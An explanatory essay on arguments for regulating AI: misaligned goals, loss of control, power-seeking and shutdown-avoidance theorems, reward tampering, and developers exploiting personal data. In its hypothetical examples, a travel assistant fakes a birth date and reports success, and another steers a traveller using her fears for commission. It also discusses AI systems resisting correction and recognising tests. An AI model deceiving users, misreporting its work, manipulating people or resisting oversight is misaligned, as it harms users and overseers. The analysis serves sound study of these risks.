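# The case for regulating AI because it could turn against human interests

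## What the claim says and where it came from

Many supporters of AI regulation argue that, without binding rules, AI could work against the people it is meant to serve. The argument combines two worries with different causes. One is that AI systems will pursue goals nobody wanted. The other is that the companies building those systems will use them, and the personal data they gather, for the companies' own ends.

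A travel assistant shows the difference. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant for a flight to Lisbon under £150. Its developer (the company or team that designs, trains and releases an AI system) has trained it by rewarding it for every trip it books within budget. The assistant finds a £140 fare for under-26s, enters a false date of birth and reports success. The traveller, who is 41, learns about this at the gate. The developer didn't want this to happen and has probably lost a customer. Suppose instead that an airline pays the developer a commission. The assistant has a year of the traveller's messages, which show that she is afraid of missing connections, and it presents that airline's more expensive direct flight as the only safe choice. In this case, the software harms the traveller by doing what its developer built it to do.

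The two problems also need different fixes. Better training methods might stop the false birth date, but they would do nothing about the commission and could make that problem worse, since a developer with firmer control over its model can steer customers more precisely. A rule that forces companies to reveal commissions might help with the commission but not with the false birth date. Some cases fall in between. A developer might reward the assistant for commission income without checking how it earns it, and the assistant might learn to leave the cheaper flights off the list. It is then hard to say whether the system or the company has turned on the traveller, and the distinction may not matter much to her.

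### Models, agents and control

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, and nobody writes its behaviour line by line. In initial training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and a computer adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. The result can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models grade its attempts, and adjust it to produce more answers like the ones graded highly. Gains in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, according to the summary of the second International AI Safety Report in the law blog post *AI Safety* (2026).

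Developers shape a system's goals indirectly, by choosing a reward that stands in for what they want. Training then favours behaviour that earns the reward. In this debate, a system's "goal" is whatever its behaviour reliably steers towards, and using the word doesn't require believing that the system wants anything. Researchers have offered several explanations of how the learned goal could differ from the intended one, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews some of them.

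An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, whereas a chatbot stops after answering. The model picks an action, such as opening a web page, other software performs it, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. The travel assistant is an agent because it can fill in forms and spend money. It may therefore take several wrong actions before anyone looks.

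The false birth date is a small case of misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that differ from what its developers or users intended. Journalists often write of AI "going rogue". *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) explains the phrase as an agent taking action beyond the task it was given. That definition is broad enough to include an assistant that added a hotel nobody had requested.

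The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control being extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts this definition. The travel assistant falls far short of it, because the traveller can complain and the developer can retrain the model or switch it off. For loss of control to occur, a system would need further abilities, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

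Not everyone uses the term so strictly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment as one possible source. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly still, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose some control to ordinary software, without any AI gaining control of anything. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) searched the AI literature and other safety-critical industries and found no common definition clear enough to act on.

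The difference between these definitions matters because two legislators can both promise to prevent loss of control while one is thinking of a faulty off switch and the other of the end of human government. The broad definitions make the danger easier to demonstrate but less alarming. Only the strict definition describes an outcome bad enough to support the most drastic rules, and that outcome has not happened.

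### What "regulation" covers

Proposals for regulating AI mostly combine a few basic kinds of rule:

- Disclosure: the developer must tell the public or a regulator certain facts, such as test results, serious incidents or who pays for a recommendation.
- Duty of care: the developer must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.
- Audit: an independent examiner checks the system, or checks what the developer says about it.
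- Licensing: the developer may not release a model, or in stricter versions may not train it, without prior government approval.
- Liability: the developer must compensate people whom its system harms.
- Data protection: companies may collect, keep and use personal data only within set limits.
- Ban: nobody may build or use a certain kind of system at all.

Liability deters harm mainly through the threat of having to pay damages afterwards. That suits harms that money can compensate, but it suits an irreversible catastrophe very badly, because there may be no court left to award damages. Licensing applies before the harm occurs. Its supporters compare AI to medicines and aircraft. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of the field's pioneers drew this comparison in October 2026. Licensing also delays harmless products.

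### From Wiener to the midterms

Samuel Butler imagined machines conquering mankind in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, turned the idea into an argument. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he discussed a *machine à gouverner* that a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had speculated about. The state would use this machine to gather data on production and markets, add the average psychology of human beings, and work out the most probable course of events. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity. He thought the real danger was that a person or a bloc would use it to increase their control over everyone else. This is close to the present argument about developers and personal data, which concerns companies and message histories instead of states and market statistics. The same chapter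 also warns that a machine able to learn might not decide as its owners would have, but Wiener still advised readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously.

Ten years later, his view had changed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people had "pooh-poohed" the danger because they assumed a machine could never do more than its makers put into it. He countered that draughts programs that learned from the record of past games could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He then described a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games would be worse, he argued, because it might win on points at the cost of national survival if the scoring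 did not match what the country really wanted.

The danger Wiener warned about requires both a wrong purpose and a machine that acts so fast, or so irrevocably, that nobody can interfere in time. If the machine is slow and its owner is attentive, a wrong purpose is only a nuisance. When people won't be able to interfere, he argued, they should make certain beforehand that they have given the machine the aim they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". He asked that human understanding of machines keep step with their performance, though he did not ask for legislation. His request is close to what people now call pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

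Until the 2010s, mostly specialists discussed the question. In January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI researchers signed an open letter drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity. The signatories thought AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, insisted that AI systems must do what people want, and called for research. A longer attachment covered the possible loss of control to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It also covered other concerns, such as privacy and lost jobs.

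The Statement on AI Risk, published in May 2023, was a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not explain how AI might cause extinction or propose any law. Some commentators suspected that it was public relations or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about the dangers of AI acting on its own from people who had invested billions in AI companies. The critics were in effect setting concern about AI developers against concern about AI itself, and the two concerns have often had rival supporters since.

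By 2025 the concern that AI could turn against human interests had entered the law. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) should identify, respond to and report. The European code treats loss of control as a risk to assess and mitigate.

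In September 2026, dozens of members of the US Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action after a researcher who had left Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Their ideas ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" to a special committee, but the Republican leadership showed no urgency (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). *‘AI could kill all humans’* (Reuters, 2026) noted that earlier warnings from inside the industry had produced a narrower response. This time some Republicans joined in, including Senator Ted Cruz. Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, which Cappelletti (2026) described as unlikely to pass in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

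British Prime Minister Andy Burnham took up the claim on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one, had come much closer in recent months. He also said the country's AI Security Institute believes, though it is not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. He wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

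It is harder to establish how many voters share the worry. According to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, campaign groups that focus on AI spent $72.3 million on the US midterm elections of November 2026. Groups that favoured safety rules or were hostile to the big technology companies spent $44.4 million of this, and the industry's allies spent $27.9 million. Gage also cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which hosts the 2023 statement, concede that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, since more voters cited matters such as corruption and the cost of living. The poll question also doesn't separate worry about misalignment from other objections, such as the noise of data centres or their effect on electricity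 bills.

### The four steps of the argument

Whichever worry it starts from, the case for regulation has to establish four things:

1. The danger exists: AI systems, or developers using them, could seriously harm people's interests.
2. Developers, customers and existing law would not remove the danger without new law.
3. New law would reduce it.
4. The reduction is worth what it costs.

People object to different parts of the argument. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought the researcher's prediction of extinction was wrong, but still wanted Congress to get a better grip on AI. President Donald Trump comes closer to denying that new law is needed. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI requires is a strong and smart president. Some legal scholars question whether law would work, because they doubt that statutes can keep up with a technology that changes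 this quickly. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who favours some action, stresses that AI must be free to flourish, which bears on the downsides of regulation.

The conclusion needs all four steps, so an opponent has to refute only one. The argument is less fragile than this suggests, because the danger does not have to be likely. A one per cent chance of permanently losing control might justify rules that a one per cent chance of an overpriced flight would not, so step 4 depends heavily on the size of the harm in step 1.

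The steps also apply differently to the two worries. The need for a law is easier to show when an assistant steers customers towards an airline that pays the developer, because the developer profits from the behaviour. A developer loses money when its assistant falsifies birth dates, so it has a reason to fix the problem without a law. A legislator can also draft a workable rule about commissions this year, but it is harder to say what a rule against misaligned goals should require, because nobody yet has a reliable way to inspect a model and certify what its goals are.

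## The case that AI systems could pursue goals against people

The argument that AI systems could come to act against people doesn't suppose that the systems hate anyone or that their developers are careless. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable than people at planning and carrying out most kinds of work.
2. Developers train these systems towards measurable targets, and the targets leave out much of what people value.
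3. A capable system pursuing almost any goal does better if it has more resources and if nobody can stop it.
4. Once such a system is out of control, people may never regain control.

If all four premises are true, a well-meaning developer could cause a permanent loss of control just by building a sufficiently capable system in the usual way. Even someone who gave each premise only a 50 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four are true at about 6 per cent.

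Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a sufficiently capable system in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a system could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, had already listed deception, persuasion, long-term planning and hacking among the abilities that leading systems were rapidly developing. Some people doubt that AI will become as capable as Amodei expects, but the other three premises can be judged separately because they concern what would happen if it did.

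### What the target leaves out

Nobody can write down everything people care about, so developers reward what they can measure. Optimizing hard for an incomplete target can fail to do any good, even if it delivers the part that the target counts, as a small example shows.

Suppose a video service splits a budget of 10 between features that keep people watching (*a*) and features that protect their well-being (*b*). Spending on either adds value, with diminishing returns. The true value of a split is √*a* + √*b*, but the target counts only *a*.

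| Split (*a*, *b*) | Score on the target | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7, 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 9, 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10, 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

If a service starts with too little of *a*, pursuing the target improves it at first, so the target looks like a good one. True value peaks at the even split. A weak optimiser that stops at 7 and 3 does almost no harm, whereas a perfect one continues to 10 and 0. The last step, from 9 to 10, loses more value than the previous four combined. The target is equally incomplete in every row, and the damage depends on how thoroughly the system pursues it, so the same flaw can do more harm as systems become more capable.

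Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, people value several features of the world, but the machine's target counts only some of them. All the features draw on shared resources, so they can't all rise without limit. The machine improves its score by any available route and keeps going as far as physical limits allow.

They first show that if this process settles, every uncounted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If an uncounted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it a little and moving the freed resources to a counted feature, so the process would not have settled.

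That outcome might still be tolerable, as 3.16 is in the example, because *b* can't fall below zero. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which true value instead falls below any given level, however low. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, which diminishing returns help to ensure. Second, at least one uncounted feature must be able to fall a very long way, such as savings that can turn into unlimited debt.

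Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's target counts only the first two. As the system optimizes that target, the true value to people rises, levels off and then drops quickly. This happens whichever two features the designers choose to count.

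The theorem applies to a machine that pursues a fixed target to the limit. Real developers change their targets all the time, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work. If people keep revising the target to count whatever matters most at the moment, a machine that doesn't waste resources will keep making things better, provided it doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react or hinder them from revising the target. The speed condition is close to what Wiener asked for in 1960. The second condition matters more here, because an incomplete target is an ordinary engineering problem as long as people can correct it. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a capable system would let people correct its target.

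### Why a system might resist correction

The travel assistant is rewarded for booking trips within budget. It can't book any while it is switched off, and it may book fewer if the developer retrains it to do something else. An assistant that could plan far enough ahead would therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown and retraining, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this point about AI systems in general in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. Bostrom held that self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources all help with a very wide range of ends. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is right, nobody can count on a very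 intelligent system to discover that its goal is foolish and drop it. In an early illustration, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that turned the whole planet and its inhabitants into computing equipment.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized and proved part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent's surroundings as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent takes the actions that collect the most reward. A state's power is roughly the reward an optimal agent could expect to collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. An agent in a powerful state is therefore well placed to pursue many different goals.

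Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can settle permanently in any one of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and the switched-off state gets the highest reward in only six. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes right. Most reward functions favour going right simply because most of the final states are on that side, so the agent needs no survival instinct to avoid being switched off.

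Turner and colleagues conclude, from proofs that cover many environments, that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones that are nothing like the game's own scoring.

The theorem needs some strong assumptions. The agent must choose perfectly and know which state it is in, and the number of states must be finite. The shutdown result also needs an agent that gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expected their main conclusions to hold for such systems too. Their method also gives equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards, whereas developers choose rewards with some care. They also had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power would take it from others, since an agent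 can keep its own options open without reducing other people's.

### How much convergence there is

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent would have desires that nobody could predict, but he still finds the argument weaker than it looks. Part of his objection is that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to have. A billion pounds would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt requires too many sacrifices and usually fails. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, draws the same distinction between what would be useful to an agent and what it will pursue.

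To test the stronger claim, Gallow draws an agent's desires at random from all possible desires and asks what it would be rational for the agent to do. Given a choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. When it has more than two options, or a series of choices to make, it leans towards actions with more predictable results, towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later.

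The last of these resembles Turner and colleagues' theorem, but Gallow shows that it has little to do with survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it lives. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so an agent with randomly drawn desires will usually favour it. Gallow also points out that an action can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

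The two analyses differ partly because they make different assumptions about what the agent can care about. In the fork example, only the final states carry rewards, while Gallow's agent can also care about what it does on the way. It might dislike interrupting its work to seize a power station, even if the power station would help with the work. Gallow grants that agents would tend to preserve their goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require this. Their argument bears more directly on what a perfectly rational agent must do than on what a trained one will do.

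The best reply to Gallow is that developers train agents to finish long and difficult tasks rather than drawing their goals at random. In many such tasks, it helps to gather money, access or computing power and to avoid interruptions. An agent could pick up these habits from the tasks, whatever else it had learned to pursue.

Training might also reward the habits by mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay in a useful intermediate position or go on to the real goal, but reaching the goal returns it to an ordinary state for a very long time. If training rewards the intermediate position even slightly, the agent can get a higher average reward by staying there forever. Similarly, a student who received a small grant for every year of enrolment might never graduate. If the intermediate position is holding money or influence, the agent would keep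 them without using them to reach the real goal.

This reply strengthens the argument but makes it less general. Whether systems seek resources now depends on the particular training method, and researchers have to examine trained systems to find out. Gallow asks for this kind of work. Developers can also do something about the problem, since they choose the tasks and the rewards.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the strength of convergence arguments still an open question. They add that even a system that wanted power might not want it enough to wipe anyone out. States also seek power, but they usually don't destroy their rivals, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

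On this evidence, "almost any goal" in the third premise is too strong. A safer claim is that some goals would give a system that plans well over long periods a reason to resist correction, and that present training methods could produce such goals without anyone intending it. This is enough to establish a serious risk, but it doesn't show that disaster is the default outcome.

### Why a failure might be permanent

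Most technologies become safer through accidents. When a bridge collapses, engineers find out why and build the next one better. This works because people can recover from the accident and try again. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warn in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that AI could break this pattern through an irreversible loss of human control. They note that companies are shifting towards general-purpose systems that act and pursue goals on their own.

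Amodei argues that a capable AI system could do a lot without a body, because it could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, and because people already do a great deal of work on behalf of someone they have never met. He also doubts that well-behaved AI systems would always restrain the bad ones, a balance of power that others would rely on. Developers across the industry use similar training methods, and many products may derive from a few underlying models, so a flaw in one could appear in most of them at once. Attack may also be easier than defence in some fields, in which case a few bad systems could do great damage even if most were good.

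These replies show that permanence is possible, but not how likely it is. It is plausible only for a system that is far more capable than the travel assistant and connected to things that matter.

### From untestable systems to a rule against building them

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article that Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell helped to write, is the best-known attempt to derive a law from these premises. It starts with an agent whose goal is known, so it doesn't need to assume random desires or convergence across all goals. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts an agent so that it collects more of a numerical reward. Suppose people give an advanced agent the objective of maximising its reward and keep the power to withhold that reward. If the agent plans over long periods much better than they do, it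 has a strong incentive to remove their control over the reward.

Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning to Jakub Kraus on the Center for AI Policy Podcast. The argument applies to an agent that is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world and that gathers information whenever it is worth the effort. The agent must also consider that tampering with the source of its reward might bring more reward, be able to test this without losing much, and be capable of a takeover. Such an agent would probably seize control of its reward and set it to the maximum. Its main remaining incentive would then be to make interruption less likely. Using more energy can always reduce the chance of interruption a little further, but never to zero, so the agent would always have a reason to use more. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

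He doesn't claim that every AI system fits this description. In the same interview he described an agent he had designed that works in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it collects before the door opens, so nothing outside the room is of any use to it. A business would find this design inconvenient. He considered the chatbots of 2024 weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. Developers have relied more on post-training since then, which has probably brought AI systems closer to the kind that worries him.

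The argument for regulation starts from a problem with testing. A car behaves the same way in a crash test as in a real crash, but an AI system may not. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a note from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, asks how anyone could find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the chance. Testers could offer it a fake opportunity, but an agent that recognised the fake would have good reason to behave well until its release. Cohen argues that years of successful tests on less perceptive agents would then be irrelevant. The worry has some basis in practice, since Amodei reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its pre-release tests as tests.

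If no test can be both safe and valid, a rule that applies only at release comes too late. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They also propose that governments require reports and tightly control the resources needed to build such agents. Cohen defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to prefer whichever plan it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. He would relax the ban once researchers knew how to make these agents safe.

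The inference is sound if behaviour is the only evidence. It would weaken if researchers learned to identify a model's aims from its internal workings, as Amodei hopes they will. The proposal also needs a workable threshold. Cohen would base it on proxies for capability and accepts that the rule would cover some harmless systems. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that the usual proxy, the scale of computation, is poor because an agent may get much of its ability from computation it does while running. He would regulate agents according to how autonomously they operate.

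### Near-certain disaster or a risk that people can overcome

People who accept most of the argument still disagree widely about the odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, wrote in 2023 that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result would be that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Gallow quotes the passage as a bolder claim than Bostrom's.

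In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI system may end up pursuing something only loosely connected with what its training rewarded. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. A superintelligence might likewise have aims that fitted its training well enough but left no room for people once it had more options. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers would have to succeed at the first attempt, because they can practise only on systems too weak to overpower people.

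Amodei rejects this, and he also rejects the view that AI systems will simply do as they are told. He thinks the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. They assume, he says, that a model pursues one narrow goal and treats everything else as a means to it. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

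Even so, Amodei keeps what he calls a more moderate version of the argument, which doesn't require AI to have a general drive towards power. Training produces strange behaviour for many reasons, and some of it will be coherent and persistent, and some destructive. A model might learn rebellion from science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that people deserve to die for eating animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else. He considers misalignment a real risk, but not inevitable and not even probable from first principles, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively. He would train models on a written statement of values, examine their internal workings, monitor them in use and publish what goes wrong. He wants legislation because some developers won't do these things voluntarily. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic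 CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies more valuable than the warnings.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei doesn't engage with the pessimists' actual arguments. The objection has some force, because convergence arguments are about what it takes to pursue an ambitious goal effectively, and the humanlike characters of present models don't change that. Amodei also says that models become more coherent over long periods as they get more capable, since longer tasks require it. If so, the single-minded planner that he calls a hidden assumption becomes a better description of AI systems every year. But a system can see that seizing power would help with a task and still not do it, as most capable people don't. To justify near-certainty, the pessimists would have to show that training can't produce such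 systems, and they haven't.

Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think they won't, and want the world to stop building towards superintelligence before this is tested. Amodei expects many of them to carry over. He would begin with laws that make developers of frontier models disclose their practices and findings, and move to stronger rules if stronger evidence of danger appears. This approach relies on the evidence appearing in time, and a model that recognises when it is being tested could prevent that.

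## The case that developers could use AI and personal data for their own ends

The argument about developers depends only on a company knowing a great deal about its customers, advising them every day and earning more when they choose one thing rather than another. It applies even without superintelligence or a technical failure.

### How personal data could turn into influence

People tell a chatbot things they would never type into a search box, because it replies in sentences and asks follow-up questions. The traveller has told her assistant about the missed connection that made her late for a funeral. From a year of such messages, the developer's software can infer unstated details such as roughly what she earns and how readily she accepts a second suggestion. The developer also chooses what the system should maximise, which might be her satisfaction, the time she spends with it or the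 commission it brings in. The system then pursues that goal through what looks like help, by choosing which flights to show her and what reasons to give for them.

She had good reason to mention her fear, because an assistant that knows about it can find her a longer stopover. A rule against collecting this information would prevent that helpful use as well as the exploitative one. The harm comes from the developer's choice of target, which she cannot see.

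She might never notice, as an invented example shows. Suppose three flights are worth £60, £55 and £30 to her after the fare, and the airlines pay the developer commissions of £0, £12 and £20. The assistant scores each flight by its worth to her plus some multiple of the commission. If the multiple is zero, it recommends the first flight. If the multiple is a half, the scores are 60, 61 and 40, so it recommends the second. She loses £5 and the developer gains £12, but she still gets a decent flight. Over ten million similar bookings, travellers lose £50 million and the developer gains £120 million. The assistant would recommend the third flight, which she might well complain about, only if the multiple were just over three or higher.

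A human travel agent on commission has the same conflict of interest, but customers can compare the advice they received, whereas an AI assistant can give every customer a different answer. The traveller doesn't see the flights the assistant left out, and if she asks whether its advice is biased, the reply comes from the same system.

Competition limits this to some extent. A rival could advertise an assistant that takes no commissions, and a leaked document could ruin a developer's reputation. These pressures are much weaker when customers can't easily judge the advice. They can compare air fares on other websites, but advice about a pension, a medical symptom or a political candidate is much harder to check.

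### Nudging for profit

The law professor Ryan Calo described much of this process in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), when chatbots were still crude. He started from Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar's 1999 theory that companies profit from predictable errors in people's judgement, for instance by charging $9.99 because it looks closer to $9 than to $10. Calo calls this "nudging for profit". Competition doesn't stop it, since a company that refuses to exploit the errors can lose business to one that does. Calo conceded that the damage had been small up to then, because people mostly paid a little too much or bought something on impulse.

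He expected digital technology to make it worse because companies could now keep a detailed record of each customer, design everything the customer sees, and choose when to approach. They could therefore look for the ways a particular person fails to pursue her own interests, instead of relying on errors that everybody makes. He imagined a doughnut shop that texts an obese man when he is least able to resist. The willpower research behind that example has since fared badly in large replications, but the argument requires only that people are easier to persuade at some times than at others.

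Calo also predicted that companies would use what they knew about people to get them to disclose more, and that they would tailor both the product and the sales pitch to each person. Both predictions fit chatbots well. An ordinary advertising system might show a direct flight to anyone who searches for direct flights. The kind of system Calo had in mind would remind one customer that he has a funeral to attend and tell another that people in his position always fly direct.

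Calo also saw benefits. Detailed records make fraud easier to detect, and a phone can compare prices in seconds. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, agreed with most of Calo's argument. But Vladeck (2014) thought regulators could do more with their existing powers than Calo thought, and that some of the restraints Calo was considering might violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

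Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* treats such practices as the basis of an economic system. She argues that companies such as Google and Facebook take human experience as free raw material. They use some of the resulting data to improve their services. They use the rest, which she calls behavioural surplus, to predict what people will do, and they sell these predictions to other businesses. In her account, competition then pushes the companies from predicting behaviour towards shaping it, because they can predict behaviour most reliably when they cause it. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a game in which players hunt imaginary creatures in real streets. Its developer charged businesses to become locations in the game, which brought players to their premises.

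The two accounts lead to different remedies. Calo wanted to change companies' incentives, for example by making them offer a paid version with better privacy. Zuboff considers the business model itself illegitimate. Both assume that personalised persuasion, which uses data about a person to tailor influence to them, works well enough to matter. The writer Cory Doctorow objected in 2020 that Zuboff had believed technology companies' boasts to advertisers, and that the companies' power comes mainly from monopoly. Experiments can settle part of that dispute, but a company with no serious competitor could exploit its customers even if its persuasion were mediocre.

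### A doctor's duties

To address the conflict of interest, Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed that the law treat companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. Fiduciaries are people who must act in someone else's interest, as doctors and lawyers must. Balkin warned in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* that a company's advice can be "inconspicuously warped" by its own ideology or by its dealings with those who want to influence its users. Under a duty of loyalty, the travel assistant could not recommend a worse flight to earn the commission, even if the developer's terms of service allowed it.

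The idea also has a legal purpose specific to the United States, where a law that stops a company from using or sharing true information may restrict free speech. Few people think that free speech entitles a doctor to sell patients' secrets. Balkin's 2014 blog post *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* therefore presents the idea as a way to protect digital privacy without violating the First Amendment.

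In the best-known reply, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen argued that the model would leave the companies' market share and their reliance on pervasive surveillance intact. They also feared that it would make people complacent and lead them to give up on stronger regulation too early. Critics also say that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American ones are, could not be loyal to users because they already owe duties to shareholders. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, responds to this criticism.

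The point about shareholders is the weaker of the two. Directors already have to keep their companies within the law even when breaking it would be more profitable, and a statutory duty to users would be one more such law. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, on his blog TeachPrivacy, says that Khan and Pozen took the proposal far too literally. He wanted to adapt ideas from fiduciary law. The LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* also presents the concept as useful mainly as a model for legislation, and notes that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary.

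Khan and Pozen's point about business models is harder to answer. Doctors can make a living by treating patients well, whereas an advertising company earns money by selling access to its users. A duty of loyalty strict enough to prevent steering would prohibit part of that business, and a looser one might change very little. But chatbots make Balkin's comparison more apt than it was in 2014, because an assistant that advises someone about her divorce is much more like a lawyer than a social media feed is.

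### What companies do with conversations now

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to users of the free version and of Go, a paid plan. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertisements were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At the end of August, advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

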